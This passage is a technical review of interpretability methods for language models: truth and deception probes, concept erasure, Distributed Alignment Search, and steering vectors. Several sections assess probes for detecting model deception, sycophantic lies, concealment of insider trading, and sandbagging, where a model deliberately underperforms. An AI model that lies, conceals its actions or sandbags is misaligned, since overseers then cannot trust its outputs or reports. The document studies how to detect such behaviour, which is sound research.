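Probes may fail on sycophantic lies partly because of the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. In two pairs of Qwen models, however, the same difference appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalized the probe's weights more strongly. The apparent change in the model can therefore depend partly on the estimator.

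### Why failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction

A probe trained on one dataset has no reason to prefer a direction that also works elsewhere. Suppose t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and m is 1 if the two things a statement mentions belong together and −1 if they don't. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have m = 1, but only the first has t = 1. Let the hidden state be

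(t + noise, 2m + noise),

where the noise in each coordinate is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.5.

In statements without "not", t and m are always equal, so both coordinates predict truth. The best probe's score for these statements is the first coordinate plus twice the second, which is the stronger predictor, and it makes almost no mistakes. In statements with "not", m is the opposite of t. The same score then averages −3 for true statements and 3 for false ones, so the AUROC falls to almost 0.

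Yet the first coordinate alone gives 97.7% accuracy on both kinds of statement. A probe trained on equal numbers of both finds it, because m is unrelated to truth in the combined data. The shared direction was also present in the first training set, but the probe could not distinguish it from a stronger direction that agreed with it there.

Real models show a similar reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated ones at every layer. The probes were nearly perfect on simple statements from layer 4 onward, but their AUROC on negated statements was about 0 in layers 4 to 10. They transferred well in the middle layers. This would fit the example if early layers mostly represent whether the terms match and later ones represent whether the whole statement is true, although transfer scores alone can't establish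 that. Either way, high accuracy within a dataset is a poor guide to which layer to use.

Bürger and colleagues (2024), whose work Ying and colleagues review, used a two-dimensional truth subspace to explain earlier failures on negated statements. This explanation allows for a single direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements, and it explains why a probe trained only on affirmative statements may miss that direction.

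A direction trained jointly on several datasets can separate true from false statements in all of them without being a general truth direction. Suppose one coordinate encodes truth in geography statements and is zero in fiction, while another does the reverse. The sum of the two coordinates separates true from false statements in both datasets and is a shared direction by the usual definition, even though the model uses a different coordinate for each. But the sum would fail on a third dataset that uses a third coordinate, so testing for a general truth direction requires a dataset left out of training.

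Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of this kind. To look for directions that generalize to different extents, they ran INLP in two stages, starting with all the datasets together. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on an insider-trading dataset. Later directions, all perpendicular to the first, also worked across datasets.

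After removing these general directions, and others shared by several datasets, Ying and colleagues ran INLP on each dataset separately. The directions it found predicted truth well in their own dataset but little better than chance in the others. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. The results support this, though the number of directions INLP finds is a poor measure of the size of a concept's subspace, for the same reason as in word embeddings.

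Ying and colleagues also used LEACE to examine the overlap. When they erased one truth type and retrained their probes, accuracy on that type fell to chance, but accuracy on the other types remained perfect within their own datasets. Transfer between the remaining types then failed for some pairs but not others. An eraser fitted on one kind of true and false statement therefore can't be relied on to remove truth from another kind. To achieve linear guardedness in each of the five types separately, an eraser would have to delete every type's offset, which could take up to five dimensions.

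### Comparing probes on the data they are used on

Low angles between probes might seem to predict successful transfer, but ordinary angles give every direction the same importance, including those in which the hidden states barely vary. Ying and colleagues instead used a Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the directions by the covariance Σ of the test data:

w₁ · Σw₂ / √((w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂)),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weight vectors of the two probes. This is the correlation between the scores that the probes give to the test examples.

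The ordinary and Mahalanobis cosines can have opposite signs. Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 100 in one coordinate and 0.01 in another, and two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is −0.98, so they seem nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.98, because the coordinate where their weights differ hardly affects their scores.

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This weakens the argument that truth directions for different tasks are unrelated because they are nearly perpendicular. However, computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires a probe trained on the target dataset, and anyone with the labels to train that probe can test the original one on the same data. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining why a probe failed to transfer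 than for predicting whether it will.

### Transfer through shared wording

Good transfer isn't conclusive either, because two datasets can share surface features. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests for this by training a classifier on the words alone and applying it to the new dataset. It uses this classifier as a baseline for the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 for two Llama 2 models.

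| Trained on | Tested on | Words alone | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" statements | "Smaller than" statements | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Wording can't explain why the probes transfer from number comparisons to translations, so this transfer is strong evidence that they found something more general. In the second row, the relation is reversed, so a classifier that memorizes which number words go with true statements gets everything wrong. The 13B model's probe does almost as badly. The 70B model's probe does much better than the classifier, but its accuracy is still close to chance.

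*Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for a deception probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct whenever the probe was trained on one subject, such as geography, and tested on another. This score may be less convincing than the 0.97, because all the subjects used the same template for deceptive statements, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. A more demanding test would change the format of the deception as well as the subject.

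### Restricting the directions a probe can use

One remedy for a probe that fails because it relies on features specific to its training data is to withhold those features from it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on a role-playing dataset and tested them on concealment of insider trading and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can.

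They ran principal component analysis on the role-playing hidden states and kept the 100 components with the most variance. A greedy search then added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved a probe's score on labelled examples from the target dataset. The search used those labels only to choose components, and the probe's weights always came from the role-playing data.

| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
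|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The greedy search needed only about 15 components, and the resulting probes performed nearly as well as those trained directly on the target data. The same role-playing labels can therefore produce a good insider-trading detector. Training an unrestricted probe on them gives a different direction, so transfer fails even though no information is missing.

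Finding the right components without labels from the target is harder. Choosing the components with the most variance worked poorly on both datasets in the table, and choosing those with the largest weights in the original probe was no better than using every direction. Yoo and Skapars therefore gave a language model the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, and asked it to describe the difference and rate how likely that difference was to generalize. Nineteen components received the highest rating in two separate runs.

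For insider-trading reports, using only these components closed 78% of the gap between the unrestricted probe and the greedy search, but for sandbagging it closed only 25%. A third target, in which the model was asked to confirm what it had done, was uninformative because the unrestricted probe already scored 0.874. The approach is promising because it needs no target labels, but these results come from one model and one training dataset. Improvement was also weakest on the target that differed most from the training data, where it is most needed.

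Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose directions before looking at any deception dataset. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer ten questions in the role of each of 16 characters: eight deceptive ones, such as a "spin doctor", seven honest ones, such as a "fact checker", and a default assistant. They averaged the hidden states over each character's answers, ran principal component analysis on the 16 averages, and kept three components. They then trained probes on hidden states projected onto those components. They built similar components for sycophancy.

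The three-coordinate probes generally transferred better between datasets than probes on the full hidden states, though some did worse on the datasets they were trained on. This trade-off is expected, since three coordinates leave little room for features that help on only one dataset. Transfer improved most between datasets where the full-state probes had transferred poorly. Components built from deceptive and sycophantic characters together also improved transfer between the two behaviours in many cases.

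Some of the individual comparisons are very noisy. The five sycophancy test sets contain 22 to 40 examples each, and with 20 examples per class, the AUROC of a probe that performs at chance has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The pattern across ten datasets, which Mahadik and Skapars also found in an 8B model, is therefore better evidence than the change for any one pair.

### Training on more varied data

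Another remedy is to vary the training data until misleading features no longer predict the label. Ying and colleagues report that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that truth probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, varied the style of the text instead. (This is not the Kumar who studied INLP.) The experiments used four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main dataset contained answers to factual questions under prompts that told the model to answer either honestly or falsely. Probes scored at least 0.998 on this dataset, but their scores fell when the prompt also told the model to write in a particular style, such as a pirate's or a robot's. In the largest model, the average score over eight styles was 0.485,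 no better than guessing.

Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. These are the average scores on the four styles left out of training:

| Model | First experiment, plain training | Second experiment, plain training | Second experiment, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

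Varied training clearly helped, but most of the 27B model's apparent recovery happened without it. Kumar used layer 34 instead of layer 27 in the second experiment, and plain training already reached 0.921 there, so the benefit of varied training should be judged by the rise from 0.921 to 0.983. The 4B model's plain score also rose between experiments, which the layer change in the larger model can't explain. In these results, the choice of layer seems to matter more than the variety of training data, although Kumar concludes that narrow training data entirely explains the poor robustness of larger models.

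It is also unclear what the improved probes detect. The model gave the correct answer despite being instructed to deceive in between 29% and 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, so it may not have lied in them. The ordinary probes identified these examples as reliably as the successful lies, and may therefore detect the instruction to deceive. That could still be useful for monitoring, but wouldn't help with a model that lies without being told to. A probe can have this limitation even if it transfers perfectly to new styles.

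Transfer between different kinds of deception was much worse. In the 27B model, a probe trained on the factual questions scored 0.147 on a dataset where answers contradicted the model's beliefs, and the reverse transfer scored 0.402. Retraining the probes at the target dataset's best layer did not improve the average. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues shows that poor transfer between pairs of datasets doesn't rule out a universal probe, although Kumar infers that it does.

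Kumar's other argument against a single deception direction is that a probe restricted to the first principal component scored only between 0.61 and 0.80, while five components gave at least 0.91. This shows only that deception is not the main source of variation in the hidden states, because the first component is the direction of greatest variance, not the best direction for predicting deception. A two-class linear probe on the full hidden state also uses just one direction, and Kumar's probes of that kind scored at least 0.998.

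### The four measures on large language models

No published study appears to have applied retention, leakage, purity and interference together to a current large language model. The closest work, *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), gives a language model prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals. It corrupts the examples, then restores either the part of the hidden state inside a proposed concept subspace or the part outside it. Comparing the effects of the two restorations is similar to comparing retention with leakage, but the effects are measured on the model's own answer instead of a probe's accuracy.

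The truthfulness experiments come close in another way, because they include probes within datasets and erasure with LEACE. To measure leakage on new data, they would need to fit the eraser and train the probe on separate examples. Four of the truth types have about 600 true and 600 false statements each. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions, but even with D set to 100 instead of 8,192, the idealized formula predicts that with this many statements a new probe could still tell true from false with 61% accuracy after erasure.

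## Subspaces that can be read and subspaces the model uses

A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses a subspace. Interventions like those in *RAVEL* test this by replacing the part of a hidden state inside the subspace and checking how the output changes. They rule out many subspaces with high probe scores, but more than one can still pass the test.

The earlier hidden state with two noisy copies of a concept shows why. Its coordinates are x₁ = s + n₁ and x₂ = s + n₂, where s is 1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the later layers use only x₁ and output its sign. An intervention replaces the position of a base example with s = −1 along some line with that of a source example with s = 1, and succeeds if the output becomes 1. For a line at angle θ to the x₁ axis, the new x₁ averages cos 2θ + sin 2θ, and its standard deviation is 0.5 at every angle.

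| Angle of the line | Retention | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (the axis the model uses) | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 22.5° | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 45° | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| 90° (the axis the model ignores) | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The intervention completely separates the two axes, which probing does not distinguish. But the intervention works best along a line halfway between the axis the model uses and the diagonal on which a probe performs best, because intervening along that line pushes x₁ to 1.41 on average, beyond its usual value of 1.

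A stricter test would single out the horizontal axis, because it is the only axis along which the new x₁ always equals the source's x₁, noise included. The same holds in more dimensions if the later layers use a single direction and the hidden states vary in every direction. The result therefore depends on whether the experimenter compares the new output with the correct label or with what the model computed for the source.

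### Distributed Alignment Search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which finds subspaces by intervention. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the task, with named variables, and works out what it would output for a base input if one variable took its value from a source input. DAS then rotates the network's hidden states for both inputs, copies some of the rotated coordinates from source to base, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as closely as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. Some rotated coordinates are left for activity that does not affect the behaviour, which *Addressing divergent representations from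 causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls the behavioural null-space.

In one of their examples, a small network outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden state is the input rotated by 20°, and it outputs "true" if the two hidden coordinates add up to more than 1.8. The hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94) for the inputs (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for (1, 1). Copying the value of the first input from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should change the output to "true". Copying the first hidden coordinate gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is only 1.54, so the output stays "false". Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output changes to "true". The subspace for the first input is therefore a line 20° away from the first hidden axis.

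Even when a network matches an algorithm perfectly, it can be unclear what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved in every intervention like a variable recording whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split this subspace into separate representations of the two words, so it held the information the model needed to work out the relation rather than the relation itself.

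### Birth years in Llama 2

Emneby and colleagues compared two kinds of probe against DAS. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and took the 4,096-dimensional hidden state at the end of the name in layer 8. They trained a least-squares probe and a series of ridge probes, which penalize large weights, to predict the person's true birth year. DAS learned the single direction along which copying the source's value brought the model's predicted decade closest to the source's real decade.

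They then tested all three directions with the same intervention. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference, in decades, between the model's prediction after copying and the source's decade. The probe error is scaled so that always guessing the average year scores 1.

| Direction | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along it | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
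| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The estimators rank in opposite orders for reading and for control. The least-squares probe has the lowest error, but intervening along its direction leaves the loss at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Intervening along the ridge probe's direction roughly halves the loss. That direction is close to the one DAS finds, although the ridge probe was trained only to predict birth years.

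The failure follows from the earlier formula for a penalized probe, in which the weight along each principal component is its covariance with the target divided by the sum of its variance and λ/N. Here N is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero for least squares. For a component unrelated to birth year, the accidental covariance in 8,000 examples is typically about 1/89 of the component's standard deviation. Dividing by the variance gives a weight of about 0.11 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.001 if it is 10. The component that varies less therefore gets a hundred times the weight for an equally meaningless correlation. Many components have such correlations, since 3,976 of the 4,096 had covariances within three standard errors of zero.

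The best ridge probe had λ = 10,000, which adds 1.25 to every divisor. This reduces the weight of a component with variance 0.01 by a factor of 126, but that of a component with variance 100 by only about 1%. Each weight still depends on the covariance in the numerator, so the penalty does not simply favour the components that vary most. The ridge direction largely ignores the component with the highest variance, 25,570.

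The low variance also limits how far the intervention moves the hidden state. Copying a value from one person to another typically moves it by 0.2 units along the least-squares direction and by 2.8 along the ridge direction. The model might respond to a larger change along the least-squares direction, but that would produce values that don't occur naturally. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS within the 100 components that had the largest least-squares weights and found no direction there that affected the output.

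Testing on new people would have revealed the problem with the least-squares probe in this case. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's stayed near 0.28. But held-out testing would not have revealed the problem in their other experiment, which used a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The correct probabilities of those states are known exactly, and the least-squares probe predicted them on held-out data about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe did. Intervening along the least-squares probe's directions still had almost no effect. Over 90% of its squared weight was on one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is probably rounding error. Software that discards such components before fitting might reduce the problem without a ridge penalty.

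Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its intervention loss, since too strong a penalty makes control worse again. Their evidence is limited because they tested only one language model and their theory covers continuous targets such as birth year, whereas most probes are classifiers. Control was also only partial. A loss of 6.4 would mean that interventions moved the model's answers a little under a third of the way to the source's decade, assuming that the answers were exactly right without intervention and that each intervention moved them by the same fraction.

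### Interventions that create an effect

DAS chooses a direction because intervening along it has the intended effect on the model's output. This does not prove that the model normally uses that direction, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an intervention can succeed even when the model does not.

Suppose a layer's hidden state is (s, 0), where s is the value of the concept, and later layers respond only to the second coordinate. That coordinate is always 0, so the layer plays no part in how the model handles s. Copying either coordinate from a source to a base does not change the output.

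Now suppose we copy the component along the diagonal from a source with s = 1 to a base with s = −1. Their positions along the diagonal differ by √2, so the intervention adds (1, 1) to the base and turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1. The diagonal correlates with the concept through the first coordinate and affects the output through the second. A search for effective interventions could easily return it.

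Makelov and colleagues found this in a real language model, on a task where the model completes a sentence by choosing between two names. DAS found a direction in the hidden units of one layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions are likely to exist in many layers of this kind. The same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact into a layer's weights even when the model doesn't store the fact there.

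Emneby and colleagues say they limited this risk by copying only values that the source really has. This is not enough, because the diagonal intervention also copies a real source value and still creates a combination, (0, 1), that never occurs. Two other features of their experiment are more reassuring. They intervened on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the illusion. The ridge probe would also give almost no weight to a coordinate that never varies, so its agreement with DAS suggests that most of the DAS direction does not come from such coordinates. The two directions are 26.3° apart, so about a fifth of the DAS direction's squared length lies outside the ridge direction.

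A useful check is to also replace the layer's whole hidden state. In the example, this gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, which shows that the diagonal is misleading. Makelov and colleagues also found a residual-stream direction for name position, and confirmed it by tracing which parts of the model wrote to it and read from it. Interventions therefore remain useful, but because of the illusion, a successful one needs to be backed by further evidence about the subspace.

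### Erasing part of speech

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a concept by erasing that concept from the model's representations. Elazar and colleagues introduced the method in 2021, using INLP to erase concepts from BERT. *LEACE* repeated their part-of-speech experiment in 2023, removing information about 18 word classes from one layer at a time and measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

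Erasing part of speech from BERT with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, did the most damage at layer 6. With LEACE, which removed 17, the damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. Where BERT appears to use part of speech therefore depends on the eraser. The INLP result is less reliable because INLP removed 20 times as many dimensions as the random projection used as the control.

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, although linear probes predict it best from earlier layers. But layer 11 is BERT's second-last layer, and erasing the concept in an earlier layer gives later layers more opportunity to reconstruct it from non-linear traces. A small effect in an early layer therefore doesn't prove that BERT doesn't use the concept there.

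To prevent this kind of recovery, they also erased part of speech from every layer at once, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted an eraser to the first layer, applied it, passed the altered hidden states on to the second layer and fitted the next eraser there. Erasers fitted separately to the untouched model might fail, because each erasure changes the hidden states of all later layers. The losses, in bits per byte of text, were as follows:

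| Condition | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Random subspace removed | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| Spectral removal (SAL) | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Removing random subspaces of the same size did almost nothing, so these models depend on something in the part-of-speech subspace. It is harder to tell how much they depend on part of speech itself. Spectral removal made LLaMA worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, without context. LEACE did the same to three of the four Pythia models. Removing part of speech should leave other useful information from the context, so much of the damage probably occurs because the frozen layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

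### Are steering vectors unique?

Researchers add a steering vector to a model's hidden state to change the model's behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. They usually compute the vector as the difference between the average hidden states for two sets of prompts, which for a two-class concept is the direction that COV finds. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that behaviour can't determine such a vector, because infinitely many other vectors have the same effect.

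Their theorem concerns small changes. Let J be the matrix of slopes that describes how each output score, or logit, changes with each coordinate of the hidden state h. Adding a vector v with strength α then gives

new logits ≈ old logits + α · Jv.

If J sends another vector v₀ to zero, then J(v + cv₀) = Jv for any scalar c, so adding v + cv₀ has the same effect as adding v.

The algebra is right, but it assumes that such a v₀ exists. A model has many more logits than hidden dimensions, so J need not send any direction to zero. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. The proof doesn't show that any single vector is sent to zero on every prompt. Even where the theorem applies, the component of v orthogonal to the directions that J sends to zero is unique. All vectors equivalent to v for that J share this component, and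 it is the shortest of them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added random vectors of length 1, perpendicular to the steering vector, and used classifiers to score the trait in the model's answers. The average difference from ordinary steering was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the threshold of 0.2 they had set for a negligible difference. In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, the averages for sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama were above that threshold, between 0.24 and 0.29.

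They also compared each steering vector with the first principal component of the hidden states for the same prompts. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. They take this as evidence that very different vectors can have the same effect. But a principal component has no natural sign, and reversing it should roughly reverse its effect. Three of the ten cosines are negative, so they apparently didn't choose the components' signs to match the steering vectors. If the vectors had strong effects, it would be very unlikely for all ten pairs of scores to match so closely. More likely, many of the vectors changed the trait only slightly.

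The logits give a more direct test. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v changed them by 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had, whereas equivalent vectors would not have changed them. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector did. A smaller change is expected, because replacing v moves the hidden state about 1.41 times as far. A model equally sensitive to every direction would have a ratio of about 0.71, and all five Qwen ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73.

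Their estimate of how many directions a model ignores has a similar weakness. They counted the directions in which the hidden states vary over 200 prompts and found between 57 and 139, depending on the model and layer. With one hidden state per prompt, the count can't exceed 199, whatever the model. A direction in which hidden states don't vary may also still affect the output, as the second coordinate does in the example of a misleading intervention. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions without variation are the ones the model ignores.

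The experiments therefore support a narrower claim, that different vectors can get similar scores for a trait while changing the rest of the output. This is still a good reason not to call a vector "the" formality direction just because it makes answers more formal. DAS-style interventions are somewhat more informative than steering because they use the direction both to measure the difference between source and base and to write that difference into the base. Adding a component along which activations don't vary, and which doesn't affect the output, leaves a steering vector's effect unchanged but weakens a DAS intervention, because DAS rescales the direction to length 1.

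### Controlling verbal number

Guerner and colleagues tested control using verbal number, a concept with a clear right answer. They took LEACE's direction for verbal number in the large GPT-2 model and Llama 2, and gave the models contexts such as "The kids", to be followed by either "walk" or "walks". To request a singular verb, they replaced the hidden state's component in the number subspace with values from other contexts that call for a singular verb, and left the rest unchanged. They counted the intervention as a success if the model then gave the singular form a higher probability than the plural, even where the plural was correct.

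The models followed the requested grammatical number almost as often as they had originally chosen the correct form. So a single direction was enough to control the choice, although it held only about half of the information about number. Guerner and colleagues conclude that controlling the choice doesn't require finding the true causal direction, as long as the subspace contains a significant share of the information.

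The test is also fairly easy to pass. It only requires the two forms of one verb to swap places in the ranking, and the intervention is applied to the hidden state from which the model directly computes the next word. The test therefore can't show how earlier layers represent grammatical number.

Control failed for grammatical gender in a French GPT-2. The requested form was the more probable one less often than the correct form was after gender had been erased. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to the model's smaller size and more limited training data. Results were also mixed for restaurant reviews, where they compared the predicted effect of changing one aspect, such as the food, with the effect of a human rewrite. For ratings on a five-point scale, their intervention's error in the direction of the effect was 0.58 in BERT, compared with 0.77 for LEACE, where 0 is perfect. In GPT-2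 the error was about 0.99 with both methods, so the direction of the predicted changes was almost unrelated to that of the real ones.
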